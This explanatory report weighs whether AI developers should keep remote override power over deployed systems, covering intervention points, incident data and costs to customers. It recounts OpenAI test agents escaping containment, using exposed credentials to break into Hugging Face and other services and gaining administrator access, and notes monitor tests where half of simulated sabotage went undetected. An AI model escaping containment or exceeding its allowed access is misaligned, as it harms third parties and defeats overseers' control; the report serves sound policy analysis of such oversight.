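# Should developers keep remote override authority over deployed AI systems?

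## What a remote override is and where it can act

A remote override is an AI developer's power to limit, pause or shut down a system from a distance after customers have started using it. Refineries and chemical plants have something similar in safety instrumented systems, separate equipment that halts a process when a measurement passes a safety limit. Remote overrides for AI became a political issue in 2026, mostly under the name "kill switch". The case for them is that a developer can notice and stop dangers that no single customer sees, and the case against them is that the developer can also cut off every customer at once, by mistake, for its own advantage or on someone else's order.

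People who work on the problem tend to dislike the phrase "kill switch", which suggests a single lever. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that the term covers "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. "Override" fits that range better because it includes slowing a system down or taking away one of its tools.

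Plant engineers use "override" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. For them, it is deliberately disabling a safety function while the plant keeps running, for instance so that a technician can test a sensor. This report always uses "bypass" for that practice and "remote override" for the developer's power to limit or stop a deployed AI system.

### The parties and the agent

The developer builds the AI model and usually also runs it as a service. The deployer is the organisation that puts the AI system into use, often a customer of the developer. The user gives the system its tasks or relies on its work. One company can fill more than one of these roles, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how to govern models after deployment, treats them separately because different parties often hold them after training.

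HubSpot, a business-software company, sells an agent builder called Breeze. OpenAI develops the underlying models, and HubSpot supplies the program that runs them. A customer firm sets up an agent and connects it to company records, and the firm's staff rely on the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agent products, describes such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's part. ChatGPT Agent is simpler because OpenAI controls the model and the program and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works.

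An agent is a model together with the program that runs it and the accounts and tools through which it acts. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, emphasizes the tools, because they let an agent take actions that a chatbot can only describe. To be included in the survey by Staufer and colleagues, a product had to work with little human oversight and pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer, a choice of tools, and the ability to handle loosely specified tasks.

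The model only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program (called a harness or scaffolding) gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model's output contains a request in a fixed format, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The program reads the request and may check it against a list of permitted actions or ask the user to approve it. It then carries out the request, using a login or access key, and feeds the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the output contains no further request.

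Breaking the cycle has different effects in different places, and Perez observes that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay invoices. The model runs on the developer's servers, the program runs on rented cloud machines, and the program holds a key to the manufacturer's bank account. If the developer stops serving the model, no new payment requests appear, but a transfer that the program has already submitted still goes through. If the manufacturer halts the program, the model can still produce requests, but they will have no effect. If the bank cancels the key, the model and the program may both keep running, but every attempt to pay will fail. Cutting power to the rented machines stops the program, along with everything else that runs on them.

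### Points of intervention

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the places where a remote override can act into levels, from the hardware up to the software and network connections through which a system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", a party with the technical control to carry out a stop, which need not be the developer. Each level also allows both targeted and broad actions. The briefing gives examples of both for the network and the infrastructure, and it lists restricting model access and blocking harnesses among the ways to stop a malicious customer.

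Two other works fill in the rest. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, name the parties that control each kind of shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that offers stops of several sizes. Combined, and with a few plain examples added, the levels look like this:

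| Level | Who controls it | A narrow action | A broad action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access (the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model) | Developer, or a cloud company that serves the model | Refuse one customer's requests | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Program (harness) | Deployer, or the seller of the agent product | Halt one request or session | Halt every agent in a company's account |
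| Accounts and keys | Whoever issued them: deployer, cloud company, bank or other outside service | Cancel one key | Cancel every credential the agent uses |
| Network | Cloud company, internet carriers and exchanges | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Infrastructure | Data-centre operator; for grid power, the utility | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre |

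A developer that only sells access to a model controls the first row. If it also sells the agent, it controls much of the second. For the remaining rows, it depends on other companies unless it owns the machines.

An override can fail at every level. According to Colgan and colleagues, cancelling keys does not work if the agent has acquired credentials that no human knows about, and shutting down the model does not work if copies are already running on other people's infrastructure. Blocking the network requires reaching many private companies, and it fails if one path is missed. Cutting a data centre off from the grid may have no effect for a while, because backup power keeps the building running. They rank this response last, as the least precise and most expensive.

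Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident. If a customer is misusing a commercial model maliciously, blocking their access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge, system owners may have to coordinate several broad stops at once. Somebody must first work out where the activity comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to reach them, and must then check that the stop worked.

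### Four forms of deployment

How much of this a developer can do alone depends mainly on where the model runs.

A developer has the most control when it hosts the model itself. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial". The developer can also act without shutting the model down, by refusing requests from one account, slowing them down, or sending some of them elsewhere. Perez gives the example of Anthropic, which used automatic filters with its Claude Fable 5 model to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

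A coding agent can run on a user's laptop while its model runs on the model developer's servers, and companies that sell agents often have no model of their own. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their thirty products relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. A decision by one of those developers can therefore affect customers it doesn't deal with directly. If an agent seller sends all its customers' requests through one account, the developer may have to stop all of them or none. However, nine of the thirty products let customers choose among model providers, so those customers could switch to another developer's model and keep working.

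In the second form, the model runs in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company or to the customer. Who has administrative control of the software matters more than where the building is. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for businesses, warns British firms that hosting a model in the UK does not prevent a technology company from connecting to the data centre and shutting the service down. But a developer can also lack this control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model for private use, trains it further and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

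Much then depends on the deployer's goodwill. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models and found commercial technology already in use for fifteen. That finding applies only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are largely one researcher's ratings; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. A developer that wants an override in this form has to build it in and write it into the contract before handing over the model.

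In the third form, the model runs on a device, such as a phone, a vehicle or a robot. The developer can send an update that limits or disables the model, provided the device is online and accepts updates. The developer can also design the system to need regular permission to keep running. Without this requirement, the developer cannot limit or disable the model on a device that stays offline. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a version of this requirement to Hall for data-centre chips, which would operate only if they received a message every minute. The same design could work on a device, but any lost connection could then stop the system. The developer therefore needs a lost-contact rule, which sets in advance whether a system that cannot reach its developer continues, continues with limits, or stops.

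The fourth form is the release of downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it, so for practical purposes the developer's override ends on the day of release. The developer can stop distributing the file, warn people about it, withdraw the licence and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but none of this stops a copy that is already running. The developer also can't rely on restrictions it trained into the model, because, as Ansari notes, further training can remove them. Controls outside the model can survive, but they belong to the platform or cloud company that hosts the copy. If someone compresses the model enough to run on a home computer, there may be no such company.

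### Capability, authority and duty

A developer's capability, authority and duty to stop a system are separate. Capability means the developer can stop the system, authority means a contract or law allows it to, and duty means it must do so.

A developer's authority to override a system can extend to reasons unrelated to danger. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's customer terms, which let the company suspend a service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would cause "a material increase in the cost". A developer can also have authority without capability. For example, a developer that withdraws the licence for downloadable weights is entitled to have existing copies shut down but cannot enforce this.

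A developer can also be required to restrict access more selectively than its systems allow. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Having the capability and authority to stop a system does not guarantee that anyone will. Perez tells of a man who fell and became caught in a station escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed a marked stop button that they needed no permission to press, but nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes, and the man died ten days later. A company has further reasons to hesitate, since stopping its own product costs money and helps its competitors. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Because of this reluctance,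 it matters whether a rule requires developers to use a switch or only to maintain one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in summer 2026, would oblige developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

Perez offers some evidence on whether the authority or the technical capability to stop a system tends to be missing. Two language models from rival laboratories coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With physical harms and agents, the technical capability was mostly absent.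 The shares are rough because they depend on the models' judgement of what people could have done, but if the pattern is right, new legal powers would do little about agents that nobody has built a way to stop.

### What companies disclose

Most public information about stop features concerns the user's stop button rather than the developer's override. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was publicly known about the thirty products they studied as of 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could run autonomously and had no documented way to stop them. The other six fit neither group. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all its agents together or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one faulty agent would also stop the working ones. In five of the thirty products, users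 could not easily intervene after submitting a task.

The researchers relied on documents and did not test the features themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some features recorded as missing may therefore exist, and some documented ones may not work.

There is less on the developer's side. In a paper dated October 2026, Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provided for halting a model already running. OpenAI does have a stop procedure outside its framework. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Axios reports that OpenAI then overhauled its response. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they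 identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems. It says the present monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is made in hindsight and concerns agents in the company's own test, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI would stop an agent working for a customer.

According to the same account, Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage at all than on automatic shutdown. In a test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials, half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught in every trial.

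MuleSoft's product offers the most fine-grained stop options of those Axios describes. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the software then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of that claim.

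## Which dangers need the developer to be able to step in

Lawmakers want AI kill switches but have not made clear when using one would be justified, as Klaassen and Frazier complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). Safety engineering at process plants offers a way to work this out. A plant has several layers of protection, including operators who answer alarms, automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Perez explains that each layer covers failures the others may miss. Before adding another layer, engineers can go through the hazards one by one and check how the existing layers would handle each one.

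The same procedure works for a remote override. For each danger, we ask who would notice it first, who could act in time, and whether the developer can do anything that people closer to the system cannot. Some frightening dangers are poor reasons to give a developer this power, because the developer could not stop the system in time.

### Five dangers

Suppose a developer updates a hosted model and the new version misreads a certain kind of invoice. Each customer sees one or two odd payments and probably blames its own set-up. The developer can compare complaints from many customers, so it is well placed to recognise a defect that affects every copy. It can also withdraw the update from everyone at once, which no customer can do. Microsoft did something similar in 2016, when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after the bot began posting racist and antisemitic messages.

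The party with the overview may be a regulator rather than the manufacturer, though. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. Central control also doesn't guarantee a quick fix. When the Grok chatbot began raising the same political topic in unrelated answers in 2025, its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Perez counts this as a case in which nobody stopped the system.

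A stop button on the user's screen is useless if the user is the source of the harm. A deployer may notice an employee who misuses a company system, but no deployer oversees a fraudster who buys access directly from the developer. The victims often find out first, and they may not know that an AI system was involved or whose it was. A developer that hosts the model receives every request, so it can look for patterns of abuse and close the account. It can also misjudge requests, since a request to analyse malicious code reads much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. Closing an account also doesn't remove what the user has already made, such as a deepfake that is still circulating.

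Someone who steals a customer's login or access key can do similar damage in the customer's name. The customer may not find out until the bill arrives. The developer can sometimes detect the theft sooner, from a sudden change in the volume or kind of requests. It can cancel any key to its own service, but not a stolen key to a bank or a cloud company.

There are few well-documented cases of such dangers. The closest comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) found in its review that the agents had also used login details exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. OpenAI worked this out afterwards and had to notify the services, because closing the accounts was up to them.

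Perez describes a simpler trick, in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. To a developer, this would have looked like an ordinary conversation. The remedy is for the agent to check who is giving the orders, and a remote override adds almost nothing to that.

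Companies also lose track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and 82% had discovered unknown agents in their systems. According to BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds*, 68% had nonetheless reported high visibility, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that companies had discontinued or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many never cleaned up afterwards, although the agents had credentials and access to live systems. The exact percentages deserve some suspicion because security vendors benefit from alarming numbers and, according to The Paypers, a company called Token Security commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance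 survey.

While a forgotten agent keeps sending requests to a hosted model, the developer receives them. The developer can't easily tell a forgotten agent from one that is quietly doing its job, but it can periodically ask the account holder to confirm that somebody is responsible, and suspend the agent if nobody replies. Monitoring software may also catch an agent that strays from its task in small steps that aren't alarming individually. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A deployer could run the same monitor, but not on an agent it doesn't know it has. If the agent has stopped sending requests, the developer sees nothing, and the remaining danger is that someone could steal the agent's key, which still works.

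Other accidents end before anyone far away could know about them. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Weeks later a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez also imagines an agent that sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. In another imagined case, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who can't stop it without an account.

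These situations call for an automatic limit or a physical button on the spot. The developer can step in afterwards to keep the same thing from happening elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its whole autonomous-driving test programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

The entries in this table rest on reasoning from these cases, not on measurement:

| Danger | Who probably notices first | Who can act in time | What the developer adds |
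| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect in every copy | Developer or regulator, by comparing cases | Developer, if it hosts the model or can send updates | A great deal: one withdrawal reaches every customer |
| User who is the source of harm | Victims, or the developer's monitoring | Developer; sometimes the deployer or a cloud company | A great deal, but only against further harm |
| Stolen account | The account's owner, or the company that issued the key | Whoever issued the key | Much if the key opens the developer's own service, otherwise little |
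| Agent nobody is watching | Often nobody; possibly the developer's monitoring | Developer, while the agent still uses its model; issuers of the agent's keys | A backstop for agents that the deployer has forgotten |
| Fast local accident | People or sensors on the spot | People on the spot, or an automatic local stop | Nothing during the accident; it can prevent a repeat |

The main reasons to keep a remote override are therefore shared defects and harmful users. An override is the wrong safeguard against fast accidents, and a company that relies on it for them may neglect the local stop that would have worked.

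### Evidence from recorded incidents

Perez's incident study, cited above, gives some idea of how often someone stops the system in such situations. In about 80% of cases, nobody did. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms run by a non-profit. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 entries it held in May 2026 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each coded the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

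The models first classified each incident by whether the AI system was central or only incidental to the harm. Perez dropped the 187 incidental cases, leaving 1,213. The models also recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was feasible but did not exist, the coding shows whether the missing piece was the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use it. Perez personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm and settled the other disputes by rule.

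An incident counts as stopped only if the system was interrupted while the harm was going on, so the mall that withdrew its robots within days of the collision does not count. 241 incidents ended in a stop and 972 did not. The largest group of stops, 76, came from private organisations' own decisions, such as withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, while platforms and cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch. That is mildly encouraging for a power that a company exercises from outside the system, but the 76 stops cover private organisations in general, and developers are not counted separately.

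In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible but did not exist. They divide as follows by kind of harm and missing piece:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
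| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Fraud and deepfakes, the typical work of harmful users, fall in the first three rows. If the coding is right, a better switch would change little there unless somebody also had the right or the duty to use it. Of the 51 physical cases with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. A company that hosts a chatbot can already cut off a conversation, so it probably lacked a reliable way to recognise the danger.

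Among systems that act over several steps with little supervision, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 15 of those 30 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents, so they are weak evidence about the office agents that companies are now deploying.

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two language models gave the same answer in 80% of incidents about what had stopped the system, but in only 60% about feasibility. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect, although this measure runs low when most cases fall into one category. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. There is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology, which depends heavily on a rule that codes deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in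 the law. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can reliably screen such content would count many of these cases as technical.

The database collects things that went wrong and that somebody reported, so it will rarely include cases where a developer quietly stopped an agent in time. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often dangerous AI systems go unstopped in general, and the study cannot measure how much good remote overrides already do.

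### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an outsider noticed and stopped an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had more control over them than a developer would have over almost any customer's agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents on its own machines with reduced safeguards, so it was the developer, deployer and user. The agents got onto the internet and looked for solutions to the test in other companies' systems, mainly Hugging Face's. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

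OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. OpenAI's technical report records that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

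Hugging Face was not especially quick either. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's own report, says the activity lasted from 9 to 13 July. Several security tools picked up signals of it, but Hugging Face did not treat them as urgent enough and was slow to connect them. The activity ended after the company's security team cut network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI-assisted monitoring with the detection and says the company did not know which model was behind the attack.

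The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned from this reply that it was the source of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

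Hugging Face's action protected only Hugging Face. The agents kept working against OpenAI's own network until 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Only OpenAI could halt them at the source, which is the incident's best argument for a developer override. Staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A company that needs ten days to find every copy on its own machines is unlikely to be faster on machines run by others.

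The test conditions limit what this incident shows about customers' agents. OpenAI had not switched on the monitors it uses for much of its other internal work. In a later evaluation, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the program and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. With customers' agents, OpenAI might therefore notice misbehavior sooner, or there might be less of it. But the missing monitors do not explain the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, because people had received an alert and investigated it before deciding. OpenAI's revised response plan includes clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

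### Objections

The incident supports the complaint that developers often can't see what is going wrong or respond too slowly, and for fast accidents that complaint is decisive. Even a developer that hosts the model sees only requests and answers, not their consequences in a customer's warehouse or bank account. If the model runs on the customer's own servers, the developer may see nothing.

For slower dangers, the developer doesn't have to be the first to notice, as long as whoever does can reach the developer. Hugging Face knew by 13 July that it had an intruder, but it didn't know whom to call. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the source, OpenAI could have stopped the agents six days earlier. An override is much more useful if outsiders can trace an agent to its developer and find someone there with the power to act.

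Strict or unpredictable overrides on hosted models might drive users to models with downloadable weights, which no developer can recall. Something like this happened during the investigation of the July intrusion. Hugging Face's staff first sent records of the attack to commercial hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, ran it on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before they need it.

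The episode is limited evidence about overrides. The filters blocked particular requests, but nobody suspended Hugging Face's account or withdrew a model from it. Hugging Face also wanted to keep the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house, which would be a reason to run a local model even if hosted ones had no overrides. And a company that distributes open models can switch to one more easily than most. One case is not enough to establish how many customers would leave, or how strict an override would have to be before they did.

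How much displacement matters depends on the danger. A fraudster who expects to lose access has a strong reason to switch to another model, and the override then only changes which tool the fraudster uses. Switching means using a less capable model while open models lag behind, but OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own models soon. Honest customers have less reason to leave, and those who do lose the protection against shared defects. Developers can weaken the incentive to leave by giving vetted users more latitude, as OpenAI did when it brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the incident. This helps with misjudged refusals but not with customers' worries about losing the service altogether.

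A third group of critics can point out that the people nearest an agent often stop it without help. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications company. The survey found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, which suggests that companies with better oversight find more reasons to intervene. These figures show that many deployers are able and willing to stop an agent, but not how much harm occurred before they did.

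People on the spot also fail to act. Aviation rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to figures Perez cites. Reminders may help. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign about the emergency buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Developers' staff hesitate too, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, so hesitation by people on the spot is not a reason to give the developer control of every stop.

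Customers who use hosted AI software may be unable to shut it down themselves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says some companies are asking AI vendors for a contractual means of stopping a system because they know that they do not control it. Such a clause can require the vendor to build and maintain the stop mechanism and let the customer decide when to use it. That would be enough when the customer is watching an agent and wants to halt it. But the developer has to be able to act on its own decision when a customer is committing fraud, or when no single customer can recognise a defect.

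## What users and customers give up

When a developer can stop a system against the customer's wishes, customers give up some control over which risks they take, and they can no longer count on their work continuing. They also lose some privacy, because the developer has to watch how people use the system to know when to step in. And they risk being cut off for the developer's own commercial or political reasons.

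### The autonomy argument

A hospital pharmacy might use an agent to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, while its pharmacists check by hand for one rare combination they know the agent misses. If the developer discovers the same flaw, reasonably regards it as a danger to patients, and withdraws the agent on a Friday night, the hospital loses a tool that was making it safer.

The developer knew about the flaw but not about the manual check. Users often know things about their own situation that a distant company doesn't, and they suffer most of the harm from a mistaken stop. A developer may stop a system too readily because it fears blame for a disaster, or too late because it worries about sales, and in either case the customer's losses have little influence on the decision. People also accept risks for their own reasons. An investor may want an agent that trades aggressively,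 and if only the investor's money is at stake, it is hard to see why a software company should make the final decision.

An old idea in republican political thought is that a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. A company whose daily work runs on a model that someone else can withdraw is in a similar position, even if nobody ever withdraws it. It may avoid criticising the developer, entering the developer's market, or trying a lawful use the developer might dislike. On this view, the developer should be unable to use the override at will, even if it makes no mistakes and promises to use the override wisely.

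### Products tied to their maker

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain made a similar case about consumer electronics. A toaster stays as it was when bought, whereas a "tethered" appliance, such as a phone or a video recorder, keeps a connection to its maker, and only the maker can change it. Zittrain accepted that this brings repairs and new features, but argued that the buyer ends up with something "rented instead of owned", even after paying the full price.

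Zittrain argued that a company may be forced to change a product in ways its customers dislike. In 2004 TiVo, which made video recorders, sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar for patent infringement, and a Texas jury found for TiVo. In August 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function within thirty days in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. No court would have sent officers from house to house to collect millions of boxes, but EchoStar could disable them with a software update. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal, and EchoStar had not yet disabled any boxes. He also found a 2001 order that required AOL to remove a music player from its users' computers through an online update.

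In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle readers without a court order. The company that had sold the books through Amazon's store did not have the rights to them. Amazon refunded the price, but one student's notes on *1984* now referred to a text he no longer had. He sued, and Amazon settled.

Zittrain describes three ways to control people through a tethered product. The maker can design it never to do certain things, change it after the sale, or use it to watch its owner. AI developers can do all three by training a model to refuse certain tasks, using a remote override, and monitoring requests. Removing the override therefore leaves customers subject to the other two kinds of control.

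Zittrain feared a wholesale shift to tethered products that would leave people with nothing else, though he did not object to every such product. Critics replied that tethered and open products could exist side by side. AI has developed that way so far, with downloadable models competing against hosted ones. As long as that continues, a customer who values independence above all can choose a downloadable model, though it will usually be less capable.

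### Commercial cut-offs

AI developers have also cut off customers for reasons unrelated to danger. Windsurf's coding tool offered users Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access, with less than five days' notice according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. Anthropic sold its own coding tool, and its rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude with their own access keys.

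Companies may generally choose their customers, and few would supply a competitor. Anthropic also gave its reasons openly. But a commercial cut-off and a safety stop use the same technical means. If a developer said it was suspending a rival for suspicious activity, the rival's users could not check whether that was true. When the conditions for an override are vague, a developer can more easily present a commercial cut-off as a safety measure.

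A remote override does the same damage to a customer's work whatever the developer's motive. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions and tests to one model, and a replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. If the override stops an agent halfway through updating a set of records, somebody has to find out which ones it changed. A subscription refund doesn't cover the cost of this work.

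### The price in privacy

How much a developer needs to know about its customers depends on the danger it wants to catch. It can often detect shared defects, stolen keys and forgotten agents without reading what customers send. To catch harmful users, it needs the content of their requests. It may also have to keep that content for some time, because each request in a fraud can look innocent on its own.

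Most of the loss of privacy falls on honest customers, because a developer that doesn't know who the fraudsters are has to check everybody. Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs, in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*, doubts that anyone could regulate criminal use of AI without some way to watch everyone's use. He would leave the job to the developers. That would keep governments at a distance, but customers would still be under surveillance, and the developer would hold a store of their business secrets that thieves could steal and courts could demand. Police have already listened to people in their cars through equipment that connected the vehicles to a service provider, as Zittrain (2008) pointed out in *The Future of the Internet*, an essay drawn from his book.

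Stopping an AI system doesn't necessarily stop data collection. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* warns that a company may hide an AI feature from its staff while the software keeps sending information to an outside model. Justin Henkel, SolarWinds' head of information security, advises customers to check that logging and storage have ended too. When Google gave its Gemini model access to Workspace users' mail and files by default in April 2026, switching off a single data source could take up to 48 hours.

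Developers can monitor less intrusively. Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, so the customer's privacy is fully protected but Anthropic learns nothing. A compromise would be to run the scoring on the customer's machines and alert the developer only when a score passed an agreed level. The developer would have to trust the customer not to tamper with the scoring, so this would suit a bank better than an anonymous account holder.

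### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Fear of a supplier's veto was an issue in a 2026 court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not consider Claude safe for either purpose.

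On 27 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government systems. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Judge Rita Lin set out both sides' evidence in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two weeks later he told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely". He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the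 two prohibitions. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in one operation, in a conversation with a software supplier. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, testified in response that once a model is running on the department's systems, the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test first. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts either, so its two prohibitions were contract terms that it had no technical way to enforce.

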